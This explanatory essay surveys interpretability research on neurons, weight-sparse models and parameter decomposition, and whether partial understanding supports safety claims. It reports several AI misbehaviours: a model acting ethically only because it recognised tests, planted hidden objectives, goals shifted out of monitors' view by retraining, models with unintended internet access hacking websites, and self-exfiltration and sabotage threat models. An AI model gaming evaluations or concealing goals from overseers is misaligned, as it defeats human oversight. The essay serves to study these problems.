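Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, looks instead at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, but in both the neuron adds the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

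In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is strong evidence against the claim that neurons are hopelessly mixed, but it covers only what a neuron adds, not what activates it. A password-cracking detector based on the John neuron would also flag Bible study discussions.

Shone and Dunlap also examined two other reasons for giving up on neurons. One was that each layer seemed to represent concepts in its own way, which would make a label from one layer useless in another. But when they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The other was that models seem to spread a single fact over many neurons. They found that this was true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to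 the fact, so a person could still read how the model recalled it. Proving that a model has lost a fact is harder, because an auditor would have to rule out all the other routes to it.

### Neurons in safety work

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from descriptions and example texts, without labelled training data. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. SAEs had likewise done worse than linear probes. For a developer with labelled examples, training a classifier is still the better choice, so the return to neurons changes little for reliable detection. Neurons could help where nobody has examples to train on, which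 is also where Marks saw the most value in SAEs.

Neurons did better at steering, where they worked about as well as trained methods. In AxBench, SAE features had done much worse than the best trained methods. Shone and Dunlap used a different test, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the work on dictionaries for steering was unnecessary.

They also used neurons to audit models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Further training changes a model's neurons but doesn't replace them, so an auditor can compare each neuron with the same one in the original model. These comparisons helped the auditor find the hidden behaviours. But the method needs a clean earlier version, and a flaw from the model's original training would be in both.

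Neurons also helped to show how methods for "unlearning" dangerous knowledge work. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested on hacking knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the lower test scores would have thought the knowledge was gone. People hoped interpretability would catch this kind of mistake, and catching it here did not require a dictionary of features.

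### What a label for every neuron would leave out

Nanda's other objection, reported by the Hindustan Times, is that researchers may come to understand some of what a neuron does without ever being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A million neurons make about 500 billion pairs, and real computations combine many more than two neurons, so researchers could not predict what a model will do from perfect labels for single neurons alone.

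Cammarata thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out a vague concept like "deception" from unlabelled neurons. He compares interpretability to a crossword, where every answer limits what the neighbouring ones can be. Tracing what drives a neuron and what uses its output does provide such constraints. But neuron labels lack a crossword's single, checkable solution, so a plausible wrong label for one neuron can make wrong labels for its neighbours look plausible too. Cammarata also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term, but he calls this idea "highly speculative".

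Even a correct account of every neuron would cover only part of the model, because attention layers don't have neurons of this kind. In principle, researchers could explain an attention score by splitting the residual stream into what each earlier part of the model wrote to it, much as Kamath and colleagues did with SAE features. The contributions from neurons would already have labels. The rest would come from earlier attention heads, and a full account would need another unit to describe what those heads do.

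## Can the weights be taken apart, or models be trained to be readable?

Every layer of a model consists of weights, including attention layers, which lack neurons of the usual kind. The weights also stay the same from prompt to prompt, so explaining them could in principle explain everything the model does. But hardly anyone can make sense of a single weight in an ordinary model. Some researchers have therefore trained new models with so few connections that people can follow them, while others try to split the weights of existing models into simpler parts.

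### Models with most of their weights set to zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself readable. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so the model has little room to spread a concept over many neurons.

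The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task they pruned the model, searching for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single entries in the lists of numbers that layers read and write) that could still do the task. They used mean ablation, which freezes each deleted part at its average activation over the training data. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

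One of the tasks is to close quoted text with the same quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote, so it marks where the quote is. Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine the circuit uses, so a person might have found it from the weights alone.

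Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

The best evidence for these explanations is a prediction about unfamiliar inputs that came true. Another circuit measures how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely for their apparent simplicity, and each still took a researcher about a day.

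### Does the model use the circuit that pruning finds?

Pruning searches for any small circuit that does the task, and the full model may do it another way. A researcher repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories, and again the sparse models usually had smaller circuits that looked readable. But pruning could also find circuits for things the model had never learned. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", and about ten nodes were enough. The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time.

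Pruned circuits also failed on new sentences that the full model handled well. The task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person named. The sentences used for pruning always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The researcher pruned the model 100 times, and 77 of the circuits did well enough on these sentences. When both people had the same gender, many of the 77 gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

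These experiments don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. The researcher set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages (mean ablation), because this gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, though, even the choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit also predicted a mistake of the full model, which an artefact of pruning probably wouldn't have done. Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits fail a stricter one, in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts.

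The objection is to pruning, and sparse training may be useful without it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero in the full model and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, for example near words like "called" and "shouted". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. The rule passed if the first recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second recovered at most 25%.

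A language model wrote short rules for when individual weights matter. On text it hadn't seen when it wrote them, the rules held reliably for about 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes weights easier to read. But most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

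### Why frontier models won't be sparse

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If that ratio held for a model that takes three months to train, its sparse equivalent would take 25 to 250 years on the same hardware. Part of the gap arises because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for multiplying blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits. Better software and training methods could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

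They would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, in the hope that sparse and dense models use similar circuits. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, it is still hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one to study existing models, with bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. In a test on four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote to the signal for a single quote and sent the change across a bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

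Bridges might eventually let researchers use sparse circuits to study a frontier model. But each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's channels, so, as with other SAEs, the explanation would leave out anything it fails to translate. The sparse model would also have to be good enough to imitate the frontier model, which would again take a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged model only on texts about one important subject, such as deception. That could help people investigate the subject, but would not give them a full account of the model.

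### Splitting existing weights into parts

Parameter decomposition takes an already trained model and tries to write its weights as a sum of simple components, of which the model needs only a few on any one input. One reason to work with weights instead of activations is that larger SAEs don't converge on one list of features. Another, which Goodfire gives, is that SAEs don't explain why features have the geometry they do.

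Each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of components plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Component $c$ measures how strongly its input points in the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$ in proportion. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A helper network looks at the model's activations on each token and gives every component an importance $g_c$ between 0 (not needed) and 1 (essential). Researchers then run the model with each component at the strength

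$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. An essential component always keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can have any strength at all. If the importances are right, the model's predictions should stay nearly the same whatever the values of $r_c$.

The method tries many combinations of removals because components can cancel each other out. Suppose three components add 3, 5 and −5 to the score of the model's answer, for a total of 3. Removing the last two together leaves the total at 3, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would count neither as necessary. But removing only the 5 lowers the total to −2. A pruning method that looks for the smallest circuit can exploit such cancellations, which may be how it found circuits for nonsense tasks.

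In the most developed version, training minimises

$$L = \beta_1 D_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c^{\,p} + \beta_4 F + \beta_5 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

Both $D$ terms measure how far the predictions move from the original model's. The values of $r_c$ are random in $D_{\text{random}}$, while in $D_{\text{worst}}$ a second optimiser, called an adversary, searches for the most damaging values. The sum penalises using many components at once. $F$ adds a penalty for components that matter on many tokens, which helps the method separate unrelated jobs. The last term keeps the remainder small.

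### From toy networks to a small language model

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). Each of their components was as large as the whole network, so decomposing a large model would have taken an impractical amount of memory. They estimated how much each component contributed to the output and used only the top few. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that scaled better and recovered known mechanisms more accurately. This version used the simple components described above and replaced the fixed "top few" with learned importances (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added the adversary and the $F$ term and decomposed a complete language model.

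Toy networks are useful for testing these methods because researchers know what the right components are. In the five-input network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, a good method should find a separate component for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms from toy models even when the mechanisms overlapped, took up several dimensions or didn't match individual neurons, attention heads or layers. It also found the attention heads that a small transformer used to continue repeated sequences.

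The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which the method covers 28 million. The rest are in the tables that convert between tokens and activations. Out of 38,912 available components, the decomposition used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed on each token. The team measured how well the model predicted text when it ran on different sets of components. They also worked out how much of its original training compute would have given the same loss:

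| What the model runs on | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed components, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed components only | 2.94 | 12% |

The SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 scored 10% on this measure after replacing the activations at just one layer. Parameter decomposition does about as well or better while replacing nearly the whole model, but the model it was applied to is tiny.

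The method also seems to avoid the splitting that was a problem for SAEs. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available ranged from half to four times the original, while transcoders on the same model used nearly all their available features. The method also works on attention layers, where one pair of components made the model attend to recent tokens. The pair acted across several attention heads at once, so studying any single head would have revealed only part of the mechanism.

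### How much of the explanation survives a strict test?

The adversary can still badly disrupt the model's predictions if it runs for enough steps. Bushnaq and colleagues had it search for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded components and measured how far the predictions moved, in the same units as the loss. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would score below 11.

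The team doesn't expect a decomposition to survive every attack, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects, each harmless alone, into one that matters. They don't know how much resistance is enough. Resistance matters because they hope to combine explanations of single prompts into explanations of whole behaviours and eventually of the model. If supposedly unneeded components can change the answer, the combined explanation may be wrong even when each separate one looked right.

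The difference can be large, as when the model closes an angle bracket. By removing all the unneeded components together, the team found a circuit of only 14 components that predicted the bracket correctly, but it failed completely when the adversary could restore some of the removed ones. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier in the same text, the circuit they found with the stricter test had 162 components.

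The decomposition also does not yet beat ordinary methods on a practical task. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on a task they had picked because it suited their method. They changed the direction that one component writes, so that the model would complete text faces like ":)" as a surprised ":o". The edit worked, but further training on 947 examples achieved the same thing with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, further training did less damage than the edit to nearby text but more elsewhere.

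### The distance to a frontier model

In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready" to use on "models people care about". But a model with a trillion parameters is about 15,000 times the size of theirs. The helper network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. If that ratio held, a trillion-parameter model would need a helper with eight trillion. The helper and the adversary's search would both have to use much less compute relative to the model.

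Decomposing only part of a model can save compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for finding only the components a model uses on a chosen set of texts. Like a bridge built for texts about deception, this could help explain a particular kind of behaviour sooner, but leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

Another approach is to do without the helper. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that each component has only a few connections. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, then trained the nonzero values further. The resulting loss was 3.44, against 3.45 for an equally sparse model trained from scratch, and the method used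 less than 1% as much text as training from scratch. They also replaced one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B.

This makes sparse connections far easier to obtain, but the components describe the original model less exactly. The loss was 3.90 before the further training, which changed the components. Yan and colleagues judge circuits by their size and by what happens when they keep or delete the whole circuit, which is a weaker test than an adversarial one. They also warn that a component may have several meanings or depend on other components. Decomposing one of the hundreds of matrices in a large model is far from decomposing the whole model, because errors build up from layer to layer.

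Methods that take less compute would still work only if large models need few enough components at a time. A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted this, writing that "things don't seem very sparse in Transformers", though small models might still have satisfying explanations. In some model families, the number of neurons needed per token rises steeply with model size. For parameter decomposition, the main figure so far is 205 components per token in a four-layer model. Researchers will have to decompose larger models to find out how fast that number grows.

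## Must a decomposition be complete to support a safety claim?

No method yet accounts for everything that even a small language model computes. The disagreement over whether the failures of SAEs are a serious delay is mainly about whether this gap matters for safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), who heads Anthropic, pointed out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by running into it, and hoped that looking inside a model might let them "systematically block all jailbreaks". Nanda (2025) once held similar hopes, but had given them up by the time he wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks that no current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems (AI far smarter than people), and he wants interpretability to be one imperfect defence among several.

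To block all jailbreaks, developers would have to know that none is left. Most of what researchers want to establish about a model requires much less.

### Four claims about a model

Suppose a developer worries that a model has a hidden goal, which it pursues without revealing it. Researchers could try to support any of these claims, with the goal as X:

| Claim | What would support it | What the unexplained part of the model could hide |
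|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | A direction that tracks X on new texts | Little that matters |
| X caused this behaviour | Changing X inside the model changes the behaviour | Other causes |
| A monitor catches most cases of X | A good catch rate on known cases | Cases unlike the known ones |
| The model contains no X | A limit on what every part of the model can do | X itself |

Researchers can be right that a model represents something while knowing almost nothing else about the model. In the harm-pressure study, Haiku's "correct answer" feature usually picked out the right option, and no discovery about the rest of Haiku would change that. Researchers may still be wrong about what a feature stands for, as with the "living room" feature that failed in French, but they can find that out by testing it on more texts, without explaining more of the model.

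Causal claims can also rest on partial understanding if they are modest. The swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento" showed that its Texas features affect the answer. It did not rule out other causes, and the graph contained a second route. A claim that X was the *only* cause is a claim about the whole model. An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is also hard to interpret. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may make up for it, so the disabled part may still matter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, lists this self-repair among the obstacles to full reverse engineering.

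A monitor needs only a known error rate, but that rate applies only to cases like those in the test. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but still miss strategic deception.

The claim that a model contains no hidden goal covers every part of the model and every input. Suppose researchers had explained all but 1% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The remaining ten billion would leave plenty of room for a hidden goal, since that is more parameters than in the whole chat model on which DeepMind's team compared SAEs with linear probes.

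### How much does a clean audit lower the risk?

A developer who can't prove that a hidden goal is absent can still have auditors look for one. The value of a clean result depends on the share of hidden goals that the auditors would have found. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) have a hidden goal, and auditors who never raise a false alarm. If they find 80% of the goals, they catch 40 and miss 10. Then 960 models pass, 10 of them with a hidden goal, so the risk for a model that passes is 10/960, or about 1.0%. With a prior probability $p$ and a detection rate $d$, the general formula is

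$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Now suppose that the goals sit where the auditors' tools work poorly, perhaps in the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reproduce, and the auditors find only 30% of them. They miss 35 goals, so the risk for a model that passes is 35/985, or about 3.6%, not much below the original 5%. A clean result looks the same to the developer either way, so one who assumes that the auditors find 80% of the goals when they find only 30% will understate the risk by a factor of more than three.

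More audits help a lot if they fail independently. A second audit of another kind, also with an 80% detection rate, would catch 8 of the 10 goals that the first one missed, and the risk would fall to about 0.2%. A third would bring it to about 0.04%. But if the second audit misses the same 10 goals as the first, the risk stays at 1.0%.

Training a model to pass an audit can hide a problem instead of removing it. Suppose the developer retrains the 40 models that failed the first audit until they pass, but in ten of them this only moves the goal to where the tools can't detect it. All 1,000 models now pass, but 20 of them (2%) have a hidden goal, including ten that the first audit missed. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep a monitor's readings out of training, but they don't always manage it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the problems Anthropic disclosed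 in August 2026 included exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure a detection rate, researchers need models whose hidden goals they already know, so they have to plant the goals themselves.

### Where partial understanding was enough

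In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model for worrying behaviour. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data, and attempts to get the model to reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find the goal.

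Some teams found the goal although none had anything close to a complete decomposition, so partial tools can find a goal that somebody has tried to hide. But we can't get a detection rate from the game, because all the teams studied the same model. Its goal came from training that left traces in the data, which the teams could search, and a goal that arose by accident might leave none. The teams also knew there was something to find. If the fourth team had been the only auditor, its failure to find anything might have been mistaken for evidence that the model had no hidden goal.

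The other success came from the audit of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, an unexpected drop from earlier results. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

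The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite all the work put into them. DeepMind's team concludes that "partial understanding sufficed", which is right for what Lindsey's team set out to do. Lindsey's team could show that the reassuring 0% was wrong without knowing how Sonnet recognised a test. They needed only a direction that represented awareness of being tested, and evidence that weakening it changed the model's behaviour.

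The steering experiments didn't show how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use. The vector suppressed only part of the awareness, so the true rate could be above 8%. It could also be lower, because steering can disrupt a model in other ways, which may have caused some of the misbehaviour. DeepMind's team calls separating such side effects from the effect of reduced awareness a core difficulty of this kind of work.

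### What did Anthropic's low-risk claim rest on?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's models up to mid-July, makes a safety claim without a complete decomposition. One of its main conclusions is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts on aims its developers would object to.

The report's very strict definition of misalignment, as Mowshowitz quotes it, applies to a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it, perhaps with tools that don't exist yet, would find it unethical or clearly objectionable. Scheming inside a single pass through the model counts, even if the output looks harmless. By this definition, even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't rule out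 misalignment, because the same feature can take part in both harmless and harmful computations.

Anthropic assesses the risk from misalignment without trying to rule misalignment out. It divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to stop. This doesn't require proving that any of these factors is zero. To use invented numbers, suppose a kind of misalignment has a 2% chance of existing and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it exists, and safeguards stop three catastrophes in four. It would add 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.05%, to the total risk.

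The argument depends heavily on Anthropic's first claim, that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly when tested on reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising what they do. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, which ordinary testing is most likely to miss. Mowshowitz thinks its argument there relies on little more than past experience.

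METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

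The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but made no redactions.

So the review supports a claim about risk but rejects a claim of absence. That position is reasonable for now, but its main support weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low for two earlier models, partly because their capabilities were limited. It also warned that "instinctual" misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed. When models can hide their reasoning well, developers will need stronger evidence from another source, and monitoring can't yet provide it. Mowshowitz notes that in one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents.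 Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

A risk assessment can leave things out, just as a decomposition can. Anthropic examines eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself out of the company, and claims that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that preparing for eight particular dangers teaches a developer little about how it would cope with one it hadn't thought of.

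### What would a proof require?

The strictest way to use an explanation of a model is to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a lower bound on accuracy, a figure the model is certain to reach, for very small one-layer models trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. A model that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 would require 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. One that takes ten-token texts with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require about 10⁴⁷ runs.

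An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose researchers believe that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. In a simplified version of the method, a program could compute how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs. The program would assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't cover. Researchers write a verifier $V(\theta, E)$, a program that takes the model's weights $\theta$ and the explanation $E$ and returns a bound that holds even in the worst case.

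If the explanation is faithful, the worst case isn't much worse than what the model really does, so the bound is close to the true accuracy. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out a lot, the verifier has to allow for much worse cases, and the bound may be too low to be useful. It would still be true, which is a great advantage over a feature label that sounds convincing but is wrong. Partly for this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations found by other means. A good explanation should give a tight bound with a short proof.

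A decomposition can be incomplete and still support a safety claim, as long as researchers can set a tight enough limit on what the unexplained part can do. Setting that limit is easier than explaining everything, but still very hard.

Gross and colleagues found that "compounding structureless errors" were a key obstacle. Suppose ten small leftover terms can each raise or lower an answer's score by 0.1. If their signs are random, they will typically change the score by about 0.3 in total. A worst-case proof must allow for a change of 1.0, in case they all have the same sign. Each further step of the computation adds more leftover terms. Bushnaq and colleagues encountered a related problem when their adversary combined supposedly unneeded components until the model's predictions became much worse.

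Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might prove what happens in typical cases instead of the worst case. That would make sense if the unexplained part of the model has no structure. But a hidden goal is a kind of structure, and if training has pushed one into the unexplained part, the typical case is the wrong one to study.

This result falls short of a safety claim in two more ways. A 99.9% bound on accuracy allows one failure in a thousand inputs, and those could be exactly the inputs that trigger a backdoor. Finding the largest of four numbers is also a precisely defined task, but nobody has a definition of deception that a verifier could check.

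### Completeness or layers?

Nanda calls the case for relying on interpretability an "isolated demand for rigor". People rightly object that a deceptive model could behave well whenever somebody is watching, and that no amount of testing can rule this out. A model that passes 1,000 random tests could still fail on up to about 0.3% of similar inputs, and the tests give no such limit for other kinds of input. But Nanda argues that the same people tend to assume interpretability has no such gap. Researchers who find no deception in a model may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure.

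A commenter on Nanda's post answered that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Nobody would then have to prove that the discarded part was harmless. The resulting model might be less capable than the original, but people could trust it to supervise other models or help with further interpretability research.

With current tools, far too little of the model would be left. Running GPT-4 on an SAE's reconstruction at a single layer badly weakened it. Another commenter estimated that existing explanations covered about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain.

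Another reply in the thread argued that the part people think they understand could still contain the deception. An SAE's reconstruction depends on the exact strength of every feature, and those numbers may carry information that is missing from the labels. Many small rules that each make sense might also have a combined effect that nobody expected. The commenter's proposal would therefore need a much stricter test of understanding than a label and a low reconstruction error.

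Defenders of completeness also object, with good reason, that layered checks greatly reduce risk only if they fail independently. A model that knew about all of them could look for behaviour that gets past every one. One commenter compared safeguards to the advantage a person gets when a far stronger chess program starts without its queen. Another replied that the program was trained for normal chess and plays badly without a queen, whereas a superintelligent system would know about the safeguards and could plan around them.

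Nanda largely accepts this for superintelligence, where he is pessimistic about every method. His case for layering methods is stronger for the systems that come before it, which could be dangerous without being able to outwit every check. A probe on such a system's activations and a second model that reads its written reasoning may well miss different things. Each added layer also makes deception riskier for the system, even if none guarantees detection. His objection to a complete account is mainly practical. He doesn't expect human researchers to produce one, though he says he can't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

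Another commenter thought that developers only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next, and don't need a complete list of a model's parts. The trend would be much easier to measure, and it may be enough for models that can't hide much. But a tool that misses some forms of deception would also show deception falling if training were shifting it into those forms.

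## What dates have researchers given, and what have they done since?

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's team reported its poor results with SAEs, Dario Amodei gave two dates for interpretability. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a more capable tool, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). It would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in even very advanced models, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit.

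Both dates are for reliable detection, not a full account of the model. The first is a company's goal, and the second is a forecast. Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, the scan would come three to nine years after the systems that most needed it. He hoped to narrow the gap by drawing more researchers into the field. He also wanted export controls on chips to give American developers a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

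Nanda was much less hopeful about fully understanding models. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said the idea "hasn't really panned out". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that in five or ten years people would understand models roughly as they understand living organisms, quite well in places but nowhere near completely. Nanda called that a great summary. This forecast covers the same period as Amodei's bet but doesn't conflict with it, because Amodei's is about detection rather than full understanding. Nanda still saw a high chance that interpretability would be a "medium big deal". In December 2025 his team wrote, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that near-complete reverse engineering felt far out of reach, though they couldn't rule it out with more time and investment.

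Cammarata was more optimistic in October 2026, and about something closer to a full account. He thought interpretability might be far more tractable than people had assumed, "possibly in the near term", which could mean one year or five. Dean Ball of OpenAI said the day Cammarata's essay came out might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. But in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, on the blog Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the field was "very far from being solved" and that Cammarata might well be wrong. Other reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected suggest that much of the excitement came from people who don't work on interpretability. Several who do, including Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's papers on large SAEs and sparse models, thought the essay was fine.

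Researchers' mood in this field changes quickly. Astral Codex Ten describes high spirits in 2023, confusion and misery in 2024 and 2025, and new excitement by September 2026. Cammarata himself had once given up on interpretability out of pessimism. So a hopeful remark that gives no year is weak evidence about when anything will happen. The work that research teams chose to do may be better evidence of what they believed.

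### DeepMind changes how it measures progress

DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority in March 2025 and described a wider change in strategy that December. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". They had judged an SAE mainly by how well it reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. They could reduce the reconstruction error, but they didn't know how low it had to be or what reducing it would let anyone do. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether SAEs could make any given activation readable, the possibility that had led them to work on SAEs.

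The team learned more from practical tests. It reduced its work on SAEs because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the amount of effort the field was putting into them, but it still considers them a powerful way to find things nobody was looking for.

The team had other reasons for the wider change too. It was disappointed with ambitious interpretability in general, including other groups' work. Most existing methods also struggled with large models that reason at length or act as agents. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth investigating immediately, such as behaving differently in tests. The team now chooses a task on which success would show real progress towards safety, and tries the simplest methods first. It aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks before looking for such a task.

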